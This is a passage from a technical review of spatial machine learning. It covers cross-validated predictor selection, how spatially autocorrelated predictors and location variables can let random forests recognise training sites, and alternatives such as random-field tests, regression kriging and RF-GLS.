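where $y_i$ is the outcome for sample $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is its value on predictor $j$. A larger penalty $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those predictors. Otto, Fassò and Maranzano (2024), in *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics*, note that this takes far less computing than a stepwise search, because cross-validation has to choose only one or a few penalties. But the fit to the training data determines which predictors survive at each penalty, so held-out places again decide only where to stop. Otto and colleagues add that the ordinary LASSO does not reliably find the right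 predictors when they are correlated, as spatial predictors usually are. An adaptive version, which penalises some coefficients more than others, can deal with that correlation, but it still takes its choices from the training fit.

### Reading the result as evidence of a shortcut

Spatial selection raised Kappa in new blocks from 0.55 to 0.56, or from 0.61 to 0.62 on pooled predictions. This gain is too small to show that the coordinates and elevation did any harm. The improvement for leaf area was larger, but it is based on only 11 circles. Stronger evidence against these predictors comes from the change in the random-fold scores, the predictors each search selected, and the maps.

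Spatial selection lowered Kappa on random folds by at least 0.12 but did not reduce performance in new blocks. The discarded predictors had therefore improved the model only at familiar places, as predictors that identify those places would. The gap between random folds and new blocks shrank from about 0.44 to 0.31 in the land-cover scores and from 0.29 to 0.08 in the leaf-area errors. The strongest evidence comes from the model that used only position and terrain, which got almost every label right at familiar places but only about 43% in new blocks, compared with 71% for the model that used all 16 predictors.

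The maps provide evidence about the areas between the polygons, where there were no labels to test against. Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*, recommend looking at the map because two models with similar scores can produce different spatial patterns. Inspection works best when there is something to compare the map with. If a model labels a field as a lake, anyone can see the error in a photograph, but a straight line in a map of soil chemistry could be an error or could follow a real geological fault.

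A gap between random and spatial scores does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. For land cover, a gap of 0.31 remained after the coordinates were removed, and some of it must arise because new places differ from familiar ones. The South American species-richness example in the CAST paper is even harder to interpret. Forward selection with kNNDM folds, which place test plots about as far from training plots as the mapped locations are, reduced 11 predictors to five and raised R² from 0.47 to 0.52. On random folds, R² stayed at 0.71. The six discarded predictors had therefore added nothing at familiar plots, which suggests redundancy more than reliance on location. The remaining five may still have let the model recognise clusters of plots.

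In that paper, Meyer and colleagues sort unsuitable predictors into irrelevant ones and "clever Hans predictors", which make a model look good through associations that hold only in the training data. Forward selection discards both without telling them apart. An analyst can get some idea of which kind a discarded predictor is by putting it back and scoring the model on both random and held-out folds. If the random-fold score rises and the held-out score does not, the predictor behaves like an identifier. If neither score changes, the predictor is irrelevant or repeats what the others supply. This check can miss predictors that identify a place only in combination, so the analyst may also want to put suspicious ones back as a group.

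The procedure selects predictors by their validation scores alone and does not measure spatial autocorrelation. Meyer and colleagues blame strongly autocorrelated predictors for the failures in Marburg, and the predictors that their search dropped do vary smoothly in space. But the search can keep a smooth predictor if that predictor improves predictions at unseen places. In *Introduction to CAST*, Meyer and Ludwig (2026) ran the search on 703 South American plots, and it selected annual mean temperature, annual rainfall, rainfall in the driest month and elevation. In Marburg, elevation varied by only about 200 m and marked out particular stands of trees. Across South America, it separates lowland forest from the Andes, so it may well help predict species richness at a new site. Whether a predictor is selected therefore depends on the dataset, the model and the folds.

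The selection can also be unstable. The CAST paper and the tutorial started from the same 11 candidate predictors for the same task, but one search ended with five predictors and the other with four. Meyer and Ludwig warn that their example is not robust and that small changes in the settings could give quite different results.

### Repeated measurements and global maps

The held-out score improved most clearly for data with many measurements per place. In *Improving performance of spatio-temporal machine learning models using forward feature selection*, Meyer, Reudenbach and colleagues (2018) modelled air temperature in Antarctica and soil water on an American farm. They scored the models both on random folds and on locations absent from training.

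| Outcome | R², random folds | R², held-out locations | R², held-out locations after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic air temperature | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Soil water | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

For air temperature, removing predictors nearly doubled R² at new locations. Meyer and colleagues later suggested that the improvement was larger than in Marburg because long time series are more strongly autocorrelated. This is plausible because a sensor's elevation and coordinates are the same in all its records, so they label the sensor, much as the random integers did for the German wells. A flexible model can learn the typical temperature for each label from a long series of records.

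With such data, the analyst must also decide whether to test the model on new locations, new periods, or both. The 2018 study held out each of these in turn. Someone who wants to fill gaps in the records of existing sensors should hold out periods, and may then find the sensor labels useful.

In *Global maps from local data*, Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues (2022) applied the procedure on a much larger scale. They reproduced three published global maps, of soil nematodes, potential tree cover and specific leaf area (the area of a leaf relative to its dry weight), and retrained the models with spatially selected predictors. In the full study, *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models* (2023), they concluded that using fewer predictors made the maps more accurate and the models easier to transfer to unsampled regions, without making predictions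 worse in densely sampled areas. They still could not produce reliable maps without gaps, because too much of the world has no field data.

They measured transferability by the area of applicability, the part of the map where predictor values resemble those in the training data. Some of this area's growth may result only from how it is calculated. If all the training plots lie between 45° and 50° north, a site at 10° north will fall outside the area when latitude is a predictor, but may fall inside it when latitude is removed, if its temperature and rainfall resemble those of the training plots. Including the site is an improvement only if the remaining predictors have the same relationship with the outcome there, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence of transferability than the larger area.

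### Scoring the selected model on separate places

The best score in a search usually overstates how well the winning predictor set performs. If 225 predictor sets were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best score would be almost 2.8 standard deviations too high on average. Real predictor sets overlap, so their scores tend to be correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. In Marburg, the researchers selected predictors and scored the final model on the same spatial folds, so the search alone could account for the rise from 0.55 to 0.56.

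When there are few places, useless predictors can also pass. A predictor might differ between the ecologist's three stations for reasons unconnected with plants. The eastern station has a one-in-three chance of getting the middle value, which would put the stations in order of species richness. A tree using this predictor would then have a held-out error of either 8.5 or 10.4 species, depending on which neighbour the eastern station more closely resembles. Both errors are lower than the 11.2 from simple averages. About three out of nine such predictors would therefore look useful.

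Nested validation removes this bias by repeating the whole search without the places that will judge its result:

1. Set aside one place or block.
2. Run the complete selection on the remaining places, using folds made only from them.
3. Train a model with the selected predictors and score it on the place set aside.
4. Repeat this for every place, and combine the scores.

The analyst then runs the selection once more on all the data to build the final model. The nested score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of predictors. For 16 predictors and 20 blocks, the nested procedure could take 20 × 225 × 19 = 85,500 models instead of 4,500. It also produces 20 separate selections. If 19 of them reject longitude, that is stronger evidence against using it than a single search could provide. If only 11 include elevation, it is unclear from the data whether elevation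 should be in the model.

An alternative that takes less computation is to set aside one group of test places before the search begins, as Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend. CAST can now make such a split with kNNDM. The error estimate then depends on a single set of places, which may be unusually easy or hard to predict. But some separation between selecting predictors and estimating error is necessary. Meyer and Ludwig conclude in their tutorial that forward selection "gives objective error estimates", but this claim is too generous when the same folds were also used to choose the predictors.

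### Later evidence

Work on other kinds of spatial model supports using spatial folds for selection. *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models* (2025) used simulations to compare candidate models whose scores differ only slightly. When spatial effects were strong, holding out blocks gave less variable scores and picked the better model more often than holding out single observations. The simulations used Gaussian statistical models rather than random forests, so they did not test CAST's search.

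The choice of folds affects a model's settings as well as its predictors. Boosting builds a model in many small steps, and the analyst must decide when to stop. In 250 simulated datasets, *Flexible nonlinear spatial autoregressive models under spatial confounding* (2026) found that tuning on random folds led to a median of about 290 steps, compared with 130 to 168 for spatial blocks. The models were meant to measure how strongly neighbouring outcomes affect each other, and included a flexible function of the coordinates. With the extra steps, that function absorbed part of the neighbour effect, and the rate of false positives roughly doubled. An analyst who selects predictors on spatial folds but tunes the model on random ones may therefore bring back some of the reliance on location.

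*Gradient Boosting for Spatial Panel Models with Random and Fixed Effects* (2026) notes that both ordinary and spatial cross-validation often let too many variables into boosted models, and adds a later step to remove some. A predictor's selection by spatial cross-validation is therefore only weak evidence that it is useful, just as its removal is only weak evidence that it is harmful.

Conversely, if the folds are too hard for the intended map, selection may discard useful predictors. Spatial blocks can change the ranking of predictor sets when they lower some models' scores more than others. For example, a predictor that helps only within 5 km of a plot will look useless on blocks that test only at 50 km, even if most of the map lies within 5 km of a plot.

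Few studies have tested forward selection broadly. Nowosad and colleagues, who include Meyer, note that most comparisons of spatial methods cover only one or two environmental phenomena, citing the Marburg study as an example. They call for shared benchmark datasets that cover weak and strong autocorrelation, even and clustered sampling, and tasks ranging from filling gaps between samples to predicting for distant regions.

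## Whether spatial autocorrelation alone is a reason to drop a predictor

Forward selection can require training thousands of models. In Marburg, three of the predictors it dropped (latitude, longitude and elevation) vary smoothly in space, so an analyst might try a quicker screen that computes Moran's I or the variogram range for every predictor and drops those above a threshold.

The screen takes only one calculation per predictor. It needs no labels, so an analyst can run it before collecting any and can't accidentally fit it to them. It also catches coordinates and distances to the corners of the map, because their variograms keep rising across the whole study area.

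### Why smooth predictors look important

There is also a statistical reason to distrust smooth predictors. Laying one autocorrelated map over another can produce a correlation even if the two have nothing to do with each other, as *Spatial Autocorrelation Can Generate Stronger Correlations between Range Size and Climatic Niches* explains. Suppose the ecologist now has eight stations with ten plots each, and compares species richness with many unrelated variables. The correlations $r$ will average zero, with a variance of roughly

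$$\operatorname{Var}(r)\approx\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_x(d_{ij})\,\rho_y(d_{ij})$$

Here $n$ is the number of plots and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between plots $i$ and $j$. For two plots that far apart, $\rho_x$ is the correlation between their values of the unrelated variable, and $\rho_y$ is the correlation between their richness values. If the unrelated variable has no spatial pattern, only the 80 terms that pair a plot with itself are nonzero. Each equals 1, so the variance is 80/6,400 and the standard deviation is 0.11. If both variables are constant within each station and independent between stations, each plot has ten terms equal to 1, which raises the variance to 800/6,400 and the standard deviation to 0.35. A correlation of 0.5 would be surprising in the first case but not in the second, where the 80 plots provide only as much information as eight independent observations.

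In *Red-shifts and red herrings in geographical ecology*, Lennon (2000) demonstrated the effect with synthetic maps. The expected size of a correlation grew with the predictor's autocorrelation even when predictor and outcome were independent, and smooth predictors came out as significant far too often in multiple regression. Lennon suspected that the environmental causes reported in the literature were "red-shifted", meaning that they included too many factors that vary over long distances, by analogy with the long wavelengths of red light.

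Other ecologists objected. *Spatial autocorrelation and red herrings in geographical ecology*, published in 2003, analysed the number of bird species across western and central Europe, north Africa and the Middle East. Richness was autocorrelated up to about 1,600 km, but the errors of a regression that included the environmental variables were not. The paper concluded that autocorrelation does not necessarily cause bias and that Lennon's general charge was unfounded. Its results were less reassuring, because generalised least squares, a regression that allows for correlated errors between neighbours, gave less weight to the smoothest predictors. Errors without autocorrelation are also weak evidence that a model isn't using identifiers, since a flexible model can remove the autocorrelation by using coordinates.

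In 2007, Hawkins, Diniz-Filho and colleagues used bird data from six regions to test whether autocorrelation shifts regression coefficients (*Red herrings revisited*). Beale, Lennon and colleagues agreed in *Red herrings remain in geographical ecology* that the coefficients are right on average, but replied that the red-shift concerns which predictors an analyst selects. In 1,000 simulated datasets without any real effects, the estimated coefficients averaged zero, but their typical size increased with the predictor's autocorrelation. An analyst who keeps the predictors with the largest coefficients will therefore keep too many highly autocorrelated ones. This reply applies directly to screening, because screening is a form of selection.

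Importance scores can favour smooth predictors too. In the master's thesis *Factors affecting variable importance estimations from species distribution models*, Harisena (2019) simulated species whose habitat depended equally on four predictors, and made one predictor gradually smoother. Harisena trained eight kinds of model on 200 random points and measured a predictor's importance by how much a model's predictions changed when another, equally smooth random map replaced that predictor. When the species responded linearly to the predictors, all eight kinds of model overrated the smoother one. If the other three had no spatial pattern, a difference in Moran's I of 0.03 was enough to cause this in most models, and a difference of 0.13 in neural networks. Random forests and support vector machines were the most robust.

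The effect was weaker for species that preferred intermediate conditions, and the later article, *When is variable importance estimation in species distribution modelling affected* (Harisena, Groen and colleagues, 2021), reports inflation only for linear responses. Some of the inflation may also come from the simulation's design, because Harisena rescaled the predictors to run from 0 to 1. A patternless map of 10,000 cells has a few extreme values, which squeeze the rest towards the middle when the map is rescaled. A smooth map keeps a wider spread, so it would have more real influence on a species that responds linearly.

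### Paintings, portraits and random maps as predictors

A model can score well with predictors that are spatially smooth but otherwise meaningless. In *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018) modelled the distributions of 509 European species from climate and terrain, and again from variables derived from paintings. They scored the models by AUC and by the true skill statistic, which is the share of presences predicted correctly plus the share of absences predicted correctly, minus 1. Most of the painting models counted as good by the usual standards, and some scored higher than the models with real predictors. The scores distinguished the two kinds of model better when the test data were far from the training data.

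Wadoux, Samuel-Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *A note on knowledge discovery and machine learning in digital soil mapping*, used portraits of soil scientists to predict soil carbon. They cropped a real carbon map, taken from a tile of a global soil dataset, to the outline of Pangaea. They then reduced 41 portraits to a single channel each and stretched them over the same outline. They trained a random forest to predict carbon from the portraits at 500 random points and tested it at 1,000 others.

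The test score was 0.67 on the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every prediction equals the measured value. The typical error was 19.8 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. Wadoux and colleagues judged this similar to the accuracy of existing soil maps, though they did not train a model with real predictors on the same points. The forest also ranked the photographs by importance. The first, a portrait of the soil scientist Alex McBratney, was more than four times as important as the last, a portrait of Georges Matheron, a founder of geostatistics.

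The portraits work because neighbouring points have similar brightness in most of the 41 images. The training points that most resemble a new point are therefore mostly nearby, and the forest averages their carbon values. The score is a fair measure of this map's accuracy, since the test points are a random sample of the area and the training points are scattered all over it. The model would be useless beyond the edge of the continent, where the brightness of a photograph has no known relationship with the soil.

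Behrens and Viscarra Rossel (2020), in *On the interpretability of predictors in spatial data science*, measured how smooth such predictors need to be. They generated Gaussian random fields, which are random maps with a chosen variogram range, and trained random forests on 100 of them at a time to predict zinc on a Dutch floodplain (155 samples), silt in the German region of Rhine-Hesse (342) and clay in a Brazilian sugarcane district (321). For each outcome they tried up to 17 ranges, from 0.1 to 5 times the outcome's own range. R² on random folds rose with the range of the fields and peaked when that range was similar to the outcome's. With only ten fields the results were less stable, but R² could still be quite high if the ranges were long, because such fields behave almost like coordinates.

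These experiments seem to support the threshold, but they also show why it is hard to set. *The relevant range of scales for multi-scale contextual spatial modelling* tested real terrain predictors at many scales and found that the useful scales were strongly related to the outcome's variogram. The random maps were also most convincing at about the outcome's range, so a threshold low enough to exclude the random maps would exclude some of the best real predictors.

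### Useful predictors that a threshold removes

Rainfall, temperature and elevation naturally vary smoothly across space, and they also affect where plants grow. Elevation misled the models in Marburg, but it does affect air temperature in Spain, where the mountains are colder than the coast. Moran's I cannot distinguish these cases, because its value for a predictor is the same whatever the analyst wants to predict.

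A threshold on spatial autocorrelation can also remove relevant distance predictors. The Meuse deposited most of the zinc on its Dutch floodplain near the riverbanks, so Behrens and Viscarra Rossel recommend distance to the river as a predictor there.

Dropping a spatially smooth cause of the outcome can also create the problem the screen is meant to prevent. *Spatial prediction of environmental processes using random forests* (2026) describes a missing smooth risk factor as a common reason for autocorrelation in a model's errors. If the analyst drops rainfall, the outcome still depends on it, and the model can recover part of the pattern by inferring each sample's location from the remaining predictors.

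Behrens and Viscarra Rossel saw this difficulty and proposed a less strict rule. They would remove a predictor only if its range is long compared with the study area and it has little local detail. They measure detail by counting the peaks and troughs in the area around the samples, and required about ten in their study. The rule keeps elevation, because the landscape has many hills and valleys, and removes longitude, which has no peaks or troughs. But a random field with the same range as the outcome can also have plenty of peaks and troughs, so the rule would keep many of the meaningless predictors.

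Dropping predictors because they are spatially autocorrelated can also remove useful information. In the Brazilian district, very coarse measures of slope direction resemble distance fields, but they are good indicators of which of two rock types lies below. At all three sites, the full set of terrain predictors scored higher than a set with coordinates and distance fields in place of the longest-range terrain predictors. Those long-range predictors may have contained more than location, but the full set was also larger, and random folds cannot show which of these explains the higher scores.

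### Identifiers that a threshold keeps

Some identifiers have no smooth spatial pattern. The table gives invented values for the ecologist's eight stations, which lie in a line from west to east. All ten plots at a station have the same values. For Moran's I, each station counts once and only adjacent stations are neighbours, so the baseline for a shuffled variable is −1/7, or −0.14.

| Variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Moran's I |
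|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude, in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Station code | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 | −0.14 |
| Limestone below (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Grazed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Fenced | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.43 |

The autocorrelation screen removes longitude but keeps the station code, which identifies the stations just as well. A variogram is no better for detecting this problem, because the code's variogram levels off once the two plots in a pair belong to different stations. Its range is therefore only about the width of a station, far shorter than rainfall's.

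The analyst could instead count plots at the same station as neighbours. The screen then flags nearly every predictor, not just the station code. Moran's I is exactly 1 for the station code and the other four variables in the table, and close to 1 for rainfall or anything else that hardly varies within a station.

Limestone, grazing and fencing are more troublesome because each looks harmless. None identifies a station alone, but each station has a different combination of the three, so a tree can isolate any station with three splits. In general, $k$ yes-or-no features can distinguish up to $2^k$ places, so ten can distinguish up to 1,024. If ten such features took random values at each of the eight stations, there would be a 97% chance that no two stations matched on all ten.

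Real datasets have many more than ten features. Hengl, Nussbaum and colleagues (2018) argue in *Random forest as a generic framework for predictive modeling* that with enough environmental and satellite variables, each point on the globe has a unique "signature", so a mapper probably does not need to add coordinates. They present this as a convenience, but it also means that scoring predictors one at a time cannot rule out that several of them together identify a location.

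A predictor without spatial autocorrelation can still let a model recognise its training sites, as the German groundwater network shows. Its 18 random integers have an expected Moran's I of about −0.01 across the 108 wells, so a threshold on Moran's I would normally keep them. But they raised the network's score at wells it had trained on and lowered it at new ones.

### Comparing a predictor with equally smooth random maps

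The amount of autocorrelation is still useful to know, because it determines how well a meaningless predictor could do by chance. An analyst can then test whether the real predictor does better.

Ecologists have used such comparisons to question the evidence that climate limits where species live. Chapman (2010), in *Weak climatic associations among British plant distributions*, compared models of 100 native plant species fitted to real climate data with models fitted to simulated data. Chapman concluded that spatial structure in the climate, rather than any effect on the plants, may account for much of the models' apparent fit and predictive power. *Opening the climate envelope reveals no macroscale associations with climate* reports that the match between climate and distribution was no better than chance for 68 of 100 European bird species. Climate could still affect those 68 species,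 because their ranges and the climate both vary so smoothly across space that the comparison rests on few independent observations and can easily miss a real effect.

To screen for identifiers, the analyst should make the comparison at held-out places. On random folds, random maps can do as well as a real cause, as they did for soil. The screen then has these steps:

1. Estimate the predictor's variogram, and simulate $m$ random fields that have the same variogram and the same spread of values.
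2. Train the model with the real predictor, and score it on held-out places that match the intended use.
3. Put each random field in the predictor's place, leave the other predictors alone, and train and score the model again on the same folds.
4. Count the fields that score at least as well as the real predictor. If there are $b$ of them, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real predictor among the candidates, so the lowest possible p-value with 99 fields is 0.01.

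The following results are invented. The ecologist starts with a rainfall-only model, which has an error of 3.0 species on random folds and 7.6 at held-out stations. They add one more predictor at a time and compare each with 99 matched fields. For the station code, a matched field is a reshuffling of the codes among the stations.

| Added predictor | Moran's I between stations | Error, random folds | Error, held-out stations | Fields at least as good | $p$ |
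|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.55 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 3 of 99 | 0.04 |
| Longitude | 0.71 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 61 of 99 | 0.62 |
| Station code | −0.14 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 70 of 99 | 0.71 |

Dropping every predictor with a Moran's I above 0.5 would remove elevation and longitude but keep the code. The comparison with random fields supports keeping elevation but not longitude or the code. Longitude and the code also cut the error on random folds by more than half, as features that identify where the training data came from tend to do.

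Unlike a plain comparison of scores, this screen accounts for chance when there are few places. With the original three stations, about one in three meaningless predictors looked useful in a decision tree, and random fields would look useful just as often. About one in six random fields would reach the lowest error a tree can achieve with such a predictor. The p-value could therefore hardly fall below 0.17 however good the real predictor was, which would show the ecologist that three stations are too few to judge it.

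The result depends on how well the random fields imitate the predictor. A standard simulation assumes that values vary the same way everywhere and in every direction, which is wrong for elevation if half the region is plain and half is mountain. Longitude has no finite range, so the analyst has to approximate it with a field whose range is as long as the study area. Eight stations are also very few for estimating a variogram, though a complete map of a predictor such as elevation can supply many more points.

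*A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) avoids the variogram by rearranging the observed values while keeping Moran's I constant. In André-Michel Guerry's social statistics from nineteenth-century France, two strongly autocorrelated variables had a correlation of 0.41, but this was only moderately high compared with the correlations from similarly autocorrelated rearrangements. The correlation of 0.49 between wealth and lottery wagers was much more unusual (p = 0.002). The method preserves the exact values but matches only one summary of their spatial pattern. A sharp step and a steady slope can have the same Moran's I, and one may be easier for a tree to exploit than the other.

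A predictor that matters can also fail to beat the random fields because it is correlated with another predictor. Elevation, for example, is closely related to temperature, while a random field is not, so elevation may add little to a model that already includes temperature. A predictor can also beat the random fields without being a cause, if it varies with one throughout the study region.

When features identify places jointly, the analyst has to replace the whole group at once. In the example of limestone, grazing and fencing, the analyst would move each station's three values together to another station. The shuffled features identify the stations as well as before but have no real connection with the plants. Testing 16 predictors separately with 99 fields and 20 folds would take 31,680 models for the fields alone, seven times the maximum for forward selection. It therefore makes sense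 to start with the predictors and groups that already look suspicious.

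## When location variables should stay in the model

Longitude didn't work for the ecologist because the plots came from a few stations and the map extended far beyond them. If the plots were spread evenly over the region, a site would usually resemble the plots nearest to it, so a variable that let the model identify those plots would be useful. Many environmental mappers therefore add location variables on purpose.

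### The case for adding location

Modellers keep location variables because they never have every relevant predictor. Suppose plant richness depends partly on soil depth, which nobody has measured. A model based on rainfall will predict too few species wherever the soil is deep. Soil depth varies smoothly, so the model's errors will be similar at neighbouring plots, a pattern called residual autocorrelation. An ordinary random forest cannot exploit this pattern because it treats the plots as unrelated rows in a table. If the forest also has coordinates, it can learn that one valley has more species than its rainfall suggests, even without soil data. In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) call such variables "proxies" because they stand in for causes that nobody has observed.

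A tree that splits on coordinates can only divide the map along north–south or east–west lines. In 2018, Behrens and colleagues proposed adding the distances from each site to the four corners and the centre of the study area. A split on one of these distances follows an arc. They argued that dividing the area this way also lets a forest learn that an environmental predictor has different effects in different places.

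In the same year, Hengl and colleagues went further in *Random forest as a generic framework for predictive modeling*. Their method, RFsp, adds the distance from each site to every sampled location, so 200 samples produce 200 extra predictors. On textbook datasets it was as accurate as kriging, the standard method of interpolation in geostatistics, and it did not require normally distributed errors or the same variance everywhere. They noted that computing time grows quickly with the number of samples, that poorly spread samples force the model to extrapolate, and that kriging can still be more accurate for small datasets with nearly linear relationships.

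Plain coordinates may be enough when data cover the whole area. In *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, Li and Peng (2025) compared coordinates with Moran eigenvectors, which are map patterns, from broad to fine, computed from the arrangement of the places. They simulated an outcome for a grid of 2,500 cells and for 3,109 American counties. The outcome depended on two predictors whose effects changed from place to place. Random forests with coordinates had a cross-validated R² of 0.86 on the grid and 0.84 for the counties, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the best sets of eigenvectors. Three other kinds of model also did better with coordinates. A linear regression without location variables reached only 0.47. However, every cell and county had data, which is the most favourable case for location variables.

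### A simulation with known answers

Milà and colleagues tested less favourable cases as well. They simulated landscapes on a grid of 300 by 100 cells and marked out two separate areas, one to sample and map and the other to represent a new region. In each landscape they generated six independent, smoothly varying predictors and combined them into an outcome:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2X_3 + X_4 + X_5X_6 + \text{error}$$

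The predictors had a variogram range of either 10 or 40 cells. Four scenarios differed in the type of error and in which predictors the model received.

| Scenario | Predictors given to the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelated error | All six | Smooth, with a range of 25 cells |
| Complete | All six | Random |
| Missing predictors | $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ | Random |
| Proxies only | None | Random |

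The researchers drew about 200 training points in four patterns: near a regular grid, at random, in 25 loose clusters, or in 10 tight ones. For each set, they trained a baseline forest without location variables and three others that added coordinates, coordinates plus Behrens's distances, or RFsp's distances to every sample. They repeated each combination 100 times, training 100 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 12,800 models in total.

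The missing-predictors scenario shows how much location could contribute. The four terms in the equation and the random error each have a variance of about 1. A model with only the first three predictors and without location leaves $X_4$, $X_5X_6$ and the random error unexplained, so its typical prediction error cannot be much below $\sqrt{3}\approx1.7$. If location predicted the two missing terms perfectly, the prediction error would fall to about 1.

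When the researchers mapped the sampled area from regular or random points, location variables usually reduced the error if there was residual autocorrelation. The benefit was larger when the predictors had the longer range. At that range, forests with location variables alone did nearly as well as forests with real predictors. In the complete scenario, location variables made little difference or slightly increased the error, because they were irrelevant.

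Location variables generally made the map worse when the points were clustered. The exceptions, such as the missing-predictors scenario with a range of 40, had loose clusters and strong residual autocorrelation. Yet the forests gave location variables more importance when the points were clustered than when they were well spread. Milà and colleagues take this as a sign that the forests used these variables to identify the clusters, as the ecologist's tree used longitude.

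In the new area, the baseline performed best in every scenario and for every sampling pattern. Even predicting the training average everywhere was better than using location alone. A tree's last split on longitude puts all sites east of the easternmost samples in the same leaf as those samples, however far away they are.

RFsp had some of the largest gains where location helped, but tended to do worse than coordinates where location didn't help. If each split chose between two predictors drawn at random from 200 distances and six real predictors, it would have no real predictor to choose 94% of the time. Saha, Basu and Datta (2020), in *Random forests for spatially dependent data*, give the same explanation for why RFsp predicts poorly when the real predictors matter much more than the remaining spatial pattern.

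Milà and colleagues also used the simulation to test whether validation can show when to keep location variables. For clustered points and for the new area, random folds made forests with location variables look as good as the baseline or better, when they were actually similar or worse. A random test sample of 100 points and kNNDM folds, which imitate the distances in the mapping task, both ranked the models correctly. This is encouraging for running forward feature selection on kNNDM folds, but the study compared only whole sets of location variables and left the stepwise search for future work.

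### Temperature and air pollution in Spain

The researchers then mapped two real outcomes across mainland Spain for 2019, using average air temperature from 195 well-spread weather stations and fine particle pollution (PM2.5) from 124 clustered stations. For each outcome, they built one model with a single strong predictor (elevation for temperature, main road density for pollution) and another with many more predictors. They then added each kind of location variable.

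The table gives typical errors, in °C for temperature and micrograms per cubic metre for PM2.5. The temperature stations were so well spread that kNNDM returned random folds, so one column per model is enough for temperature.

| Location variables added | Temperature, elevation only | Temperature, full set | PM2.5, roads only, random folds | PM2.5, roads only, kNNDM | PM2.5, full set, random folds | PM2.5, full set, kNNDM |
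|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 0.82 | 3.60 | 3.76 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Coordinates | 0.91 | 0.79 | 2.69 | 3.60 | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| Coordinates, corners and centre | 0.92 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 3.65 | 2.43 | 3.04 |
| Distance to every station | 1.01 | 0.86 | 2.64 | 3.94 | 2.39 | 3.33 |

For temperature, adding coordinates to elevation more than halved the error and raised R² from 0.51 to 0.90, close to the full set's 0.92. Someone without satellite data or land-cover maps could therefore make a good temperature map from elevation and coordinates. Once the model had the full set, location variables made almost no difference.

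On random folds, coordinates also appeared to improve the roads-only model for pollution, cutting its error by a quarter and raising R² from 0.13 to 0.37. On kNNDM folds, R² was between 0.01 and 0.04 with or without location variables, although these variables accounted for 79% to 95% of the importance in the forests that had them. Coordinates also increased the share of Spain outside the model's area of applicability from 1.5% to 13.5% and produced visible artefacts on the map. Adding distances to every station to the full set of predictors lowered R² on kNNDM folds from 0.30 to 0.17.

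The stations were arranged differently in the two cases, and pollution was also less strongly autocorrelated than temperature, so the Spanish data alone cannot show which difference mattered more. The researchers varied the two separately in simulations and found that both mattered.

### Modelling the dependence between errors

A mapper can exploit residual autocorrelation without giving the model any location variables. Regression kriging splits the outcome into two parts:

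$$Y(s)=m(X(s))+w(s)+\varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the part explained by the predictors at site $s$, $w$ is a smooth spatial pattern that they do not explain, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The mapper proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a model using only the environmental predictors.
2. Subtract its predictions from the measured values to get the residuals.
3. Estimate from a variogram how the similarity of residuals declines with distance.
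4. At each new site, estimate the residual from those at nearby samples, and add it to the model's prediction.

Suppose the ecologist's rainfall model predicts six species too few at one plot, and there are no other plots nearby. If residuals 5 km apart have a correlation of 0.6, and we ignore noise, a site 5 km away gets a correction of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 species. At 20 km, where the correlation might be 0.1, the correction is 0.6 species. At greater distances it shrinks to zero, leaving a prediction based only on rainfall. By contrast, a decision tree that has learned to add six species east of a certain longitude adds all six at every site beyond that line, no matter how far away.

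Regression kriging has a weakness when a random forest supplies the first step. The forest is fitted as if the errors were independent, so a strong spatial pattern can distort what it learns about the predictors. Saha and colleagues designed RF-GLS to avoid this. An ordinary tree chooses its questions and leaf values to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. RF-GLS minimises a generalised least squares criterion instead:

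$$\frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{Z}\boldsymbol{\beta})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{Z}\boldsymbol{\beta})$$

The matrix $\mathbf{Z}$ records which leaf each of the $n$ samples belongs to, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains the leaf predictions, and $\mathbf{y}$ contains the measured outcomes. The matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how strongly the errors at each pair of places vary together. If the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the method becomes an ordinary random forest.

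$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ makes the model treat neighbouring samples as partly redundant. Suppose a leaf contains ten plots from one station, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and one isolated plot. An ordinary tree weights all eleven plots equally, so the station gets 10/11, or 91%, of the weight. Generalised least squares counts the ten plots as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent ones, so the station's weight falls to about 52%, provided the errors in this leaf are uncorrelated with those in other leaves. RF-GLS also removes the correlation before drawing the random samples for each tree, and kriges the residuals as a final step.

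RF-GLS did well throughout Saha and colleagues' simulations, whereas RFsp did badly when the unexplained spatial pattern was weak and regression kriging did badly when it was strong. Milà and colleagues added clustered samples and smoothly varying predictors, which those simulations lacked. RF-GLS matched or beat the best ordinary forest, with or without location variables, in every combination they tried, including the new area. Its advantage was largest when errors were autocorrelated and samples were well spread.

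### A broader comparison in 2026

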